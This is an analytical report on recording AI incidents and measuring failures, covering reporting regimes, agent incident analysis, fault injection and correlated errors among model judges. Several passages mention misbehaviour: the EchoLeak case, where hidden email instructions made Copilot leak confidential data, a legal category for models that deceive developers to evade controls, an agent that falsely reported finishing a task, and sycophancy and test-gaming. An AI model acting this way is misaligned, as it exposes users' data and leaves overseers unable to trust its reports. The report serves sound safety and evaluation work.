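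But a new class would require analysts to decide whether a model was pursuing a strategy or had made a mistake, which can be difficult, as Gui's ambiguous file searches show. It might also make it easier for developers to blame the model for a grader they built badly. Avižienis and colleagues complained in 2004 about new names for old threats, and the old names are mostly adequate here. The tendency is a development fault, and the plan is an error. Their categories of intent don't capture whether an error adapts to the checks around it, but analysts could record that as a separate property. Engineers could also measure coverage against agents trying to get past the monitor.

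## What an incident report should record

People write incident reports after an AI system harms someone, or nearly does, to help prevent a repeat. A report can describe the harm, the bad service that led to it, the wrong state inside the system, and the cause. Most existing schemes record the harm in some detail. Fewer cover causes, and hardly any collect evidence of the wrong state, although an engineer may need that evidence to choose a repair. A label that sounds like a diagnosis may be too broad to guide that choice. For example, "incorrect verification" covered five kinds of origin in the agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

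*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main schemes and found that they differ on what counts as an incident, how to classify it and what to report. The study used published frameworks and company policies, so it shows what information the schemes call for, but not whether that information helps anyone prevent incidents.

### What existing schemes ask for

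The AI Incident Database is a public collection built largely from news articles. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. One of the sets of labels it hosts, the goals, methods and failures taxonomy, records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical cause of the incident. Most of the "failures" in this taxonomy are faults in the dependability sense. Editors mark each label "known" or "potential", so readers can distinguish findings from guesses. But nobody has applied the taxonomy to the whole database, and news articles rarely contain enough evidence to identify a precise cause. For example, the database listed "distributional bias" as the cause when a Korean chatbot insulted minorities. A developer can't tell from that label whether to change the training text or the instructions to the people who rated answers. Another set of labels,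 from Georgetown University, covers only harm.

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a framework with 29 criteria as a proposed common standard for incident reports, though it is not a law. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as one of the more analytical schemes. People filing a report state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose among categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and can describe what went wrong in the data, the model or the wider system. They also state which groups the incident affected, such as children or businesses.

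Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents: deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published, a provider must report once it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first but must then investigate. On the European Commission's form, the provider initially has to state only what went wrong and the likely cause. Authorities can demand the system's documentation and training data, and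 sometimes its source code, to obtain internal evidence that the report doesn't contain.

The duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it may have little effect yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Digital Policy Alert lists the reporting duty as already in force for regulated products, but a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until the rules defining such systems take effect.

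Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and, where possible, a description of the outputs that led to the incident.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was an early test of incident reporting under the EU AI Act. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act made it reportable but may not cover future incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected and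 what the companies had changed. A good first report would have included at least some of these basic facts.

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives a short list of what a report must contain, namely the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. If the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, it would probably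 be reportable in California only under the deception category.

| Scheme | Harm | Cause | Internal evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, methods and failures taxonomy | No, but other labels in the database cover it | Yes, marked known or potential | No | Voluntary; covers part of the database |
| OECD framework | Yes, in detail | Yes, in categories | Not specifically | Proposed common standard |
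| EU, Article 73 | Yes, if serious | Likely cause first, then an investigation | On request | In force, but most high-risk rules are postponed |
| EU, Article 55 | Yes, if serious | Root cause analysis, in the draft code | Relevant outputs | In force |
| California, SB 53 | As part of the nature of the incident | No | No | In force since January 2026 |

None of these schemes routinely collects the logs or written reasoning that could reveal an error in the dependability sense.

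### A tendency logged as an incident

The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. One entry from March 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Rising Vulnerabilities Lead to Social and Cybersecurity Harms*, combines a Stanford study of sycophantic language models with a security company's report that AI-related vulnerabilities rose 34.6% in 2025. The monitor classified the pair as a single incident that had caused psychological, economic and human rights harm. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for the classification.

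The entry doesn't identify a product, a user or a date on which anything went wrong. The study of sycophancy describes a tendency, which is closer to a fault than to a failure, and the vulnerability figure is a statistic about many products. Both sources may describe harm that had already happened, as the monitor reasoned, but a reader can't tell from the entry when service was bad or what restored it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, had a model version, a start date and a rollback.

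A database that mixes incidents with tendencies will also give misleading counts. One entry can cover flattery that reached millions of people, and another a single wrongful arrest. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. The simplest remedy is to keep tendencies in a separate list and link each incident to the tendency it may illustrate.

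### What news reports leave out

The largest recent study of public incident records examines responses to incidents rather than their causes. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC collection, with one news article for each. They used GPT-5-mini to extract every action anyone took after the incident, and it found such actions in 6,902 of the articles.

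The researchers sorted these actions using a list from MIT that drew on 831 recommended safety measures. The list had no separate category for many of the actions, so they added nine types of response, including suspending a product, going to court, paying compensation and denying the problem. Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries, depending on the database, contained at least one of the added types.

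Popchanovska and colleagues point out that lawsuits and public statements make the news, while retraining and engineering fixes usually stay inside the company, so these records don't show that companies sue and deny more than they repair. They also didn't check whether anyone carried out the reported actions or whether the actions worked. A reader of these databases can therefore learn that a company apologized without learning whether the fault is still there.

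A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and found 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others left out a hedge or an attribution that was in the article, which can make an allegation read as fact. The researchers didn't remove incidents that appeared in more than one database, so the totals count some events twice.

### A framework for incidents involving agents

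Investigators with access to internal records can go further. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to the airline's practices. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The table shows where each falls on the dependability chain.

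| Category | Examples | Place on the chain | Where the mapping slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Feedback that rewards agreement; a vague system prompt; software that doesn't filter inputs | Development faults | A reward function can also count as part of the task, and so as context |
| Contextual factors | A web page with hidden instructions; an unavailable tool; an unclear request | External faults and activation conditions | Giving an agent more access than it needs is a design decision, and so a development fault |
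| Cognitive errors | Overlooking an input; misunderstanding it; choosing a bad plan; carrying out a plan badly | Failures of the model, which become errors in the agent | The name suggests a hidden state, but the definition covers only visible behavior |

The mapping is weakest for cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues define them as "observable flaws" in an agent's outputs or behavior, because they don't want to assume that agents think like people. That is sensible, but a flaw in a model's output is already a failure of the model. If a coding agent plans to write a piece of code that already exists, the investigator can see and record the plan, but can only guess that the agent failed to notice the existing code.

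EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why an incident report should include a guess about the model's cognitive error. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The system factor was software that didn't block the malicious input or the leaking output, and the contextual factor was the email. Ezell and colleagues give two possible cognitive errors: Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a request from the user, or it may have recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Both would produce the same leak. Clearer marking of outside text might prevent the first error, but it wouldn't prevent the second, because Copilot would already have identified where the commands came from.

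To choose between such explanations, an investigator needs evidence, and the most useful part of the framework is its list of what to keep:

- **Activity logs:** the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including any written reasoning. The reasoning can reveal a false assumption, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version, a log of recent changes, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. Investigators need these to rerun the incident, and sometimes need access to the model itself.
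- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, and any errors they returned.

Ezell and colleagues don't expect all of this in the first report. Developers would include what isn't sensitive and keep the rest for investigators who ask.

### A form that follows the chain

A report form can keep the links apart by giving each its own field. It should start by naming the system and its boundary, since the same event can be a failure of the model and a harmless error in the product. Eight fields follow:

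- **Observed failure:** what the user received and how it differed from correct service, without a diagnosis.
- **Evidence of error:** any wrong state that someone has actually seen, such as a false note in memory.
- **Hypothesized faults:** one line per suspected cause, each marked "tested", "supported" or "guess". A cause counts as tested only if someone has removed it and measured the effect, or has isolated the faulty part and shown that it gives wrong results.
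- **Activation conditions:** the inputs, settings and circumstances that seem to bring the failure on.
- **Detection:** who or what noticed the problem, and whether the system gave a warning.
- **Duration:** when the bad service began and ended, with each date marked known, estimated or unknown.
- **Restoration:** what ended the bad service, and whether the suspected fault is still present.
- **Harm:** who was affected and how badly, including "none".

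Existing reports show why some of these fields need to be separate. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same kind of self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. The injuries were similar, so the crashes would look alike on a form that didn't record activation conditions. The detection field matters because automatic monitors miss many incidents. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, and people also found most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant. Duration and restoration need separate fields because a single "end date", as on the Commission's form, could mean either the end of the harm or the repair of the system.

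A 2025 court filing is a good test case because the lawyers had to explain under oath what they had done. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, a lawyer used three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini) to outline a brief about a dispute over evidence. A second law firm used the outline in the brief. The entries below come from the May 2025 order by the special master, whom the court had appointed to handle such disputes. In this example, the system is the two firms and their tools, and its service is the brief.

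| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed failure | About 9 of the 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the decisions didn't exist, and several quotations were false. |
| Evidence of error | The outline contained the false research before the brief did. State inside the AI tools: *blank* |
| Hypothesized faults | At least one tool tends to invent citations: supported. Which tool: *blank*. Neither firm checked the citations: supported, by sworn statements. The second firm didn't know that AI had produced the outline, and didn't ask: supported, by sworn statements. |
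| Activation conditions | A request for help outlining a legal brief. Prompts, model versions and settings: *blank* |
| Detection | The special master looked for two of the decisions and couldn't find them. Any warning from the tools: *blank* |
| Duration | From the first brief, through a corrected version that still contained false material, until the special master rejected both |
| Restoration | The firms first removed only the two decisions he had asked about. He later struck every version of the brief. Any change to the tools: *blank* |
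| Harm | The other side spent time and money, the client didn't get the evidence it wanted, and the firms had to pay about $31,000. |

The outline is recorded as an error because the system boundary includes the law firms. For a company that makes one of the tools, the same outline would be a failure caused by an error inside its model.

The blanks are informative too. Without the logs, the report shouldn't blame any one of the three tools. Gemini is the only general-purpose tool among them, but Popchanovska and colleagues cite a study of specialized tools sold by two large legal publishers in which each tool made things up over 17% of the time. The companies behind the three tools might have been able to fill in several blanks, but probably no law described here would have required them to, because the harm was too small and not of a kind those laws cover.

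The form also records the missing citation check, which is easy to overlook when the failure is just called a "hallucination". Courts had been punishing this mistake since at least 2023, when two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed cases that ChatGPT had made up. The firms could have prevented the *Lacey* failure by looking up 27 citations, without knowing anything about the model.

### Leveson's objection

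Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argues that chains of events are a poor way to explain accidents. An accident can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely. Investigators who follow a chain backwards also tend to stop at a broken part or a careless operator and leave out the managers and regulators who shaped the situation.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. As Popchanovska and colleagues summarize it, regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the technical process, while feedback about what is happening flows up. Accidents occur when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the feedback is missing, wrong or late.

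Language model systems can fail even when every component works as designed. This happened when Wu's assistant went silent for 13 hours, so a search for a broken component would have found nothing.

A defender of the 2004 taxonomy can answer that it doesn't require a single chain or a broken part. Several faults can contribute to the same failure, and any system can be part of a larger one that includes people. The fault in Wu's assistant was in the design that connected the components. In *Lacey*, the larger system was two law firms, and its faults included a missing check and a handover in which nobody mentioned AI.

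This reply works for description, since any missing constraint in a STAMP analysis can be recorded as a fault in some larger system. It is less convincing for investigation, because the taxonomy lets the analyst decide where to stop. The analyst often works for one of the organizations involved and has a reason to stop early. An analyst at a software company may stop at the lawyer who didn't check the model's output, while one at a law firm may stop at the model that made things up. STAMP makes this harder because it requires the analyst to examine every level of control.

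Feedback is also hard to describe as a chain. In the GPT-4o episode, users' approval probably helped cause the flattery and then made it look like a success. An analyst can list that approval both as a fault in training and as a check with low coverage, but the two entries don't show that each made the other worse.

A partial remedy is to require at least one entry under hypothesized faults that identifies what check or feedback should have stopped the incident and who was responsible for it. This takes a reporter a few minutes. It doesn't replace a full analysis of control, which is worth doing after a death or a large intrusion but not after every bad citation.

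### Near misses

The special master in *Lacey* wrote that the false authorities had at first persuaded him and had almost ended up in a judicial order. That part of the case was a near miss. The EU's Act and the OECD's framework define an incident as requiring actual harm, although the OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, and California accepts it only in the deception category. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

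In terms of the chain, a near miss is an error or failure that did no harm, either because something stopped it or by luck. Recording near misses helps show how well protections work. The travel company's reviewer caught 120 of 150 bad answers, a coverage of 80%. If the company recorded only the 30 that reached customers, it couldn't calculate the coverage. If that number rose to 40, the company couldn't tell whether the model had got worse or the reviewer had got careless.

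A busy service may catch thousands of errors a day, and writing a report on each would make the few that matter hard to find. A company could count all the errors automatically and write reports only on a random sample, plus any that could have caused serious harm. Each report should also record whether a check or luck prevented the harm, since avoiding harm by luck is no reason for confidence in the system.

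### Confidentiality and the cost of long forms

The most useful fields are also the most sensitive, because logs contain users' private conversations and details of a fault can help attackers or competitors. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The public will get an annual summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

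Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when a company keeps naming the same fault without repairing it. The form could be split so that the evidence, prompts and detailed fault hypotheses go only to investigators, while the observed failure, detection, duration, restoration and harm, which can usually be shared with names removed, are published. The law can also reduce the fear of blame. The Commission states that reporting an incident under Article 55 isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

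Evidence can also be deleted before anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that it had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. If a court finds a false citation two months after a lawyer typed the prompt, the log may be gone. A report should therefore trigger an order to preserve the related logs, even before anyone knows whether they matter. Repairs can destroy evidence too. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

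If a form is long, people who are busy restoring service will leave fields empty or fill them with guesses, and some authority will have more to read. Incident reporting for language models could follow the example of cybersecurity. Since September 2026, manufacturers selling digital products in the EU have had to report severe security incidents in stages. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists these as a warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that assessment. Manufacturers submit each notification once, through a platform that passes it to the relevant authorities.

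The eight fields suit the same schedule, because people see failures before they understand them. On the first day, a reporter can usually describe the observed failure, how it was detected and the harm so far. Activation conditions and first guesses about faults can follow within 72 hours. Evidence of error, tested causes and proof that a repair worked may take the full month. For a minor incident, the first-day fields may be enough, as long as the reporter leaves the rest blank rather than guessing.

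## What an evaluation should measure

An evaluation estimates how often a system will fail, usually with one score, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly. That score counts failures but leaves out how often a fault became active, how many errors the system caught, and how many went uncaught but did no harm.

### Splitting a failure rate

Suppose the travel company's assistant sometimes misreads the date of a booking. A program checks each draft and corrects some of these errors. Others do no harm, because a customer who is well inside the 14-day limit gets the same answer even if the date is off by one. For a single class of fault like this, let:

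- **a** be the share of requests that activate the fault and so produce an error
- **c** be the coverage of the checks, meaning the share of those errors that they catch and correct
- **p** be the share of uncaught errors that reach the user as failures

Then:

**failure rate = a × (1 − c) × p**

The table applies this to 10,000 requests and to two possible improvements.

| Version | a | c | p | Errors | Uncaught errors | Failures |
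|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 70% | 50% | 300 | 90 | 45 |
| Better model | 2% | 70% | 50% | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Better check | 3% | 80% | 50% | 300 | 60 | 30 |

Both improved versions score 99.7%, so nobody can tell from the score whether the company improved the model or the check. The difference matters if the company later uses the model in a product without the check. The better model would then cause 100 failures in 10,000 requests, and the original 150.

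Software testers have long split failures in a similar way. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, written by Voas and Miller in the early 1990s, describes a method called PIE. For each place in a program, PIE estimates how often inputs reach that place (execution), how often a deliberate mistake there changes the program's state (infection), and how often a changed state alters the output (propagation). If putting a random value into a variable changes the output in 3 of 10 runs, propagation is about 0.3. The first two steps correspond to a, and the third to p. For numZero, a is 100% and there are no checks, so the failure rate equals p.

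Voas and Miller worried about code with low propagation because its faults are hard to detect by testing. A low p is good for users today, but a change elsewhere in the program may allow the same errors to reach the output. They advised programmers to make such code expose more of its internal state.

The formula is exact if someone measures all three numbers on the same requests. It is approximate when a company measures them separately, or changes one and assumes the others will stay the same. Suppose 200 of the 300 errors are easy to catch, and the check finds 95% of those but only 20% of the other 100. It then catches 210 of the 300, or 70%. Now a new model eliminates 100 of the easy errors. The value of a falls to 2%, but the check catches only 115 of the remaining 200 errors, so coverage drops to 57.5%. The company gets about 43 failures instead of the 30 it expected.

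Long agent runs are harder to describe this way because one request can contain several errors, an error can cause others, and an error that a check has removed can come back.

### Planting faults

Collecting natural errors is slow when only 3% of requests produce one. Engineers can instead use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and watching how the system responds. If the travel company puts 200 wrong dates into drafts and its check catches 140, the measured coverage is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%.

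The planted dates should resemble the assistant's own mistakes, or the result will be misleading. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found gaps between the faults that existing tools simulate and the failures that occur in real systems.

Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, tested what agents do when their tools go wrong. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) were given five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or working out how long ago Newton discovered gravity. Each model attempted every task three times under each of five faults, for 225 runs in all. The table combines the results for the three models.

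| Fault in the tool | Correct answer | Wrong answer, no warning | Timeout | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be reached | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Replies slowly | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never replies | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Returns an obviously garbled result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns a slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

(For the last row, the paper's text gives 26 wrong answers, but its table adds up to 24.)

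The agents usually ignored garbled results and worked out the answer themselves. When the result was only slightly wrong, they passed on a wrong answer more than half the time. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the kind of error, and a company that tested its agent only with crashes and garbled results would overestimate coverage.

Such a test is easy to misread, as the row for tools that never reply shows. In all 15 correct runs, the agent solved the task without calling the tool, so the planted fault never became active. The runs therefore don't show that any model can cope with a tool that hangs, only that o3, which accounts for 9 of them, relied less on tools.

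*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, a larger study that Iannillo also worked on, based its mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public tool-server projects. It used six types: small changes to characters, substituted words, the wrong type of data, an explicit error message, a delayed reply and no reply. Explicit errors made up 71% of the mix, and 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every later call. The researchers warn that public bug reports overrepresent persistent faults because those are the easiest to report.

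Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. In each framework, they ran every task three times with no fault injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although the agents still finished more than 90% of their runs. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the margin of error was wide.

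Agents built with the LangChain framework lost the least. Those built with the framework from the MCP-Bench benchmark may have done worse only because they called more tools and met more faults, an average of 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain. In the formula, their a may have been higher and their c no lower. The number of faults doesn't explain why agents built with OpenAI's framework also did worse than LangChain's, since they met only 1.8 per run, but that difference could be due to chance.

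In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, sometimes because the agent never called a tool. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Without those 55 runs, the drop in the completion score is 67% instead of 60%. An evaluator who plants faults should therefore record which ones became active.

The evaluator should also record what the agent told the user. When a fault is permanent and no other tool can do the job, the best available answer may be that the tool is broken. That honest answer will probably get as low a completion score as an invented result, even though only the honest one warns the user.

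### Checking what an agent leaves behind

An evaluator can look for errors directly by comparing the state of an agent's surroundings before and after a run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this with working copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each run starts from identical data. When it ends, a program lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent passes only if it made all the expected changes and no others, apart from details such as timestamps.

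In one task, Box contains two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent has to delete the misplaced copy and tag the other. An agent that did both but also deleted an unrelated file would fail. Many tests would pass it because they check only whether the intended result is present. They would also pass the travel company's refund agent if it issued two refunds for one booking.

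Nine models attempted 224 tasks. Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 76% of them and Llama 4 Scout passed 29%. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize research files into a hub, a kind of shared space in Box that gained API commands in July 2025. Without the documentation, the model tried the wrong part of Box's API, got empty responses, and reported that it had finished. Someone who graded only that final message might have believed it. With the documentation, the model created the hub and checked its contents.

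Pysklo and colleagues also had another model label the errors in 4,032 of the runs. When agents had the relevant documentation, about 55% of the runs with an error in executing a request still passed. No run passed if the agent had chosen the wrong endpoint, the address for a particular operation. So (1 − c) × p was roughly 45% for execution errors and 100% for wrong endpoints, and an average of the two would not accurately describe either kind of error.

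A comparison of states misses errors that leave no trace in the data, such as when an agent reads a confidential file without changing it, or deletes a record and restores it before the run ends. An evaluator needs the activity log to find these errors.

### Matching the test to its use

The value of *a* depends on what people ask. Engineers describe this with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request a system will receive and how likely each one is. A company can build one by sorting the requests in its logs by kind and counting how many there are of each.

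Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, built operational profiles into a method called HIP-LLM. One of their experiments mixed two reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% right on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, while GPT-4o got 91% and 55%. Weighting these results by two different profiles gives:

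| Profile | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10% RACE-H, 90% BoolQ | 89% | 87% |
| 90% RACE-H, 10% BoolQ | 85% | 59% |

The models look almost equal under the first profile and very different under the second. The 55% may be a mistake, because elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, which its results table contradicts. But the arithmetic holds for any model that is much better at one kind of task than another.

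HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and each one fails with probability f:

**reliability over n tasks = (1 − f)^n**

With 45 failures in 10,000 requests, the travel assistant has a 64% chance of handling the next 100 requests without a failure. With 30 failures, the chance is 74%. This probability is often more useful than a percentage of correct answers, because a tour operator who sends 100 requests a day can see from it how likely a day without failures is.

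Nobody knows f exactly, so HIP-LLM combines test results with earlier beliefs about the model. It uses a range of such beliefs and reports a range of estimates. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses, and the earlier beliefs count as one to three extra heads and one to three extra tails. The estimated chance of heads then ranges from 29% to 43%. The method also uses results on one kind of coding task to inform the estimate for another, but it treats coding and reading as separate.

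The independence assumption is reasonable if every task starts in a new chat. It fails for agents that remember earlier tasks, because one false note in memory can cause many wrong answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention treating a whole session as a single trial, as engineers do with some industrial control software. They also assume that the grader is always right, which is often untrue when the grader is another language model.

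### When judges make the same mistakes

In a common-mode failure, several components fail together in the same way, usually because their faults have a common origin. This is why two copies of numZero can't check each other. Evaluators who use a panel of language models as judges rely on the models to make different mistakes.

There is strong evidence that different language models often fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

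When a language model judges other models' answers, its own errors distort the scores. It marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models. It also marks correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong, so it understates the accuracy of stronger models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

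**effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ 4.13). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen with independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. On two of the three sets of questions, the best single judge clearly beat the whole panel, and on the third they were almost equal.

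People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of these "errors" are minority readings. An evaluator also couldn't have known which judge was best without the human labels. The result is still a good reason not to treat a panel's unanimous verdict as proof.

Newer and more accurate judges also make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that multiple, two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 49 comparisons in 1,000, instead of the 6 expected if their errors were independent.

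Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading judges from different companies were slightly more accurate on their own (93.3% versus 91.5% for the mixed panel). On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better. More independence therefore helps only if the added judges are good enough.

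Using a different kind of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. The travel company could do something similar. Suppose a judge model approves 9,950 of the assistant's 10,000 answers, and a person rereads a random 500 of those and finds 5 wrong. The judge has probably missed about 100 failures, twice as many as the 50 it reported. With so few found, the true number could be from about 30 to 230, but the company at least knows it can't rely on the judge's count.

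The same problem affects coverage. If the company also uses a language model to check drafts, that model is likely to miss many of the assistant's errors, even if it catches most of the errors that people plant.

### Tests for the three misbehaviors

A test for fabrication has to give credit for abstaining, for example by stating a penalty for wrong answers. It should also report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single score can improve when a model learns more or when it guesses more.

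Measuring sycophancy requires paired prompts that contain the same facts and differ only in what the user believes or which side the user is on. The difference between the two results estimates the effect of that change. If a model is wrong on 10% of questions asked neutrally and on 25% when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestion accounts for about 15 percentage points. An evaluator who used only the second kind of prompt would attribute all 25 points to sycophancy.

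To detect specification gaming, evaluators have to check the grader against the intended task. They can have a person read a sample of the solutions that passed, or include tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, which a model can pass only by cheating. Evaluators should also record why each run ended, so that they don't count a crash in the harness as a bad decision by the agent.

### Cost and access

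All this takes more work than running a benchmark. The 1,350 runs with faulty tools used small models on consumer computers and took about 58 hours of computing, plus 18 hours for a model to judge the results. The researchers also had to collect and classify thousands of bug reports to make the faults realistic.

But testing one link can require far fewer trials than waiting for failures. If the travel company tested its old and new date checks on 10,000 requests each, it would expect 45 failures with the old check and 30 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Planting 300 errors for each check would usually be enough to distinguish 70% coverage from 80%.

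This approach saves more testing when failures are rare and serious. Directly confirming that the company meets its visa limit of one failure in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 requests. Suppose the company finds no visa errors in 3,000 drafts, which suggests the model makes them less than once in 1,000 requests. It then plants 300 visa errors, and its checks catch them all. Even if the checks caught only 90% of real errors, the company would meet its limit. This shortcut depends on the planted errors being reasonably similar to real ones, so the company should also keep counting actual failures.

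Access is a more serious obstacle. Most of these tests don't require reading a model's activations, which outside evaluators usually can't do. The fault injector sits between the agent and its tools and requires no change to either, and Pysklo and colleagues built their copies of office services from public documentation. But both methods require an evaluator to connect the agent to substitute tools, which a finished consumer product may not allow.

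An outsider can estimate coverage if the company provides a version with its checks switched off. In the original example, the assistant would cause 150 failures without the checks and 45 with them, so the checks stop 70% of them. This equals the coverage, c, if the errors the checks catch would have caused failures as often as the ones they miss. A company may refuse, since an unprotected version is riskier to share and may make the model look bad. If it does, the evaluator can report only the overall failure rate.

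That may be enough for a customer choosing between two finished products, provided the test matches the customer's own requests. A developer deciding what to repair needs more, as does a company that plans to put the same model behind different checks.
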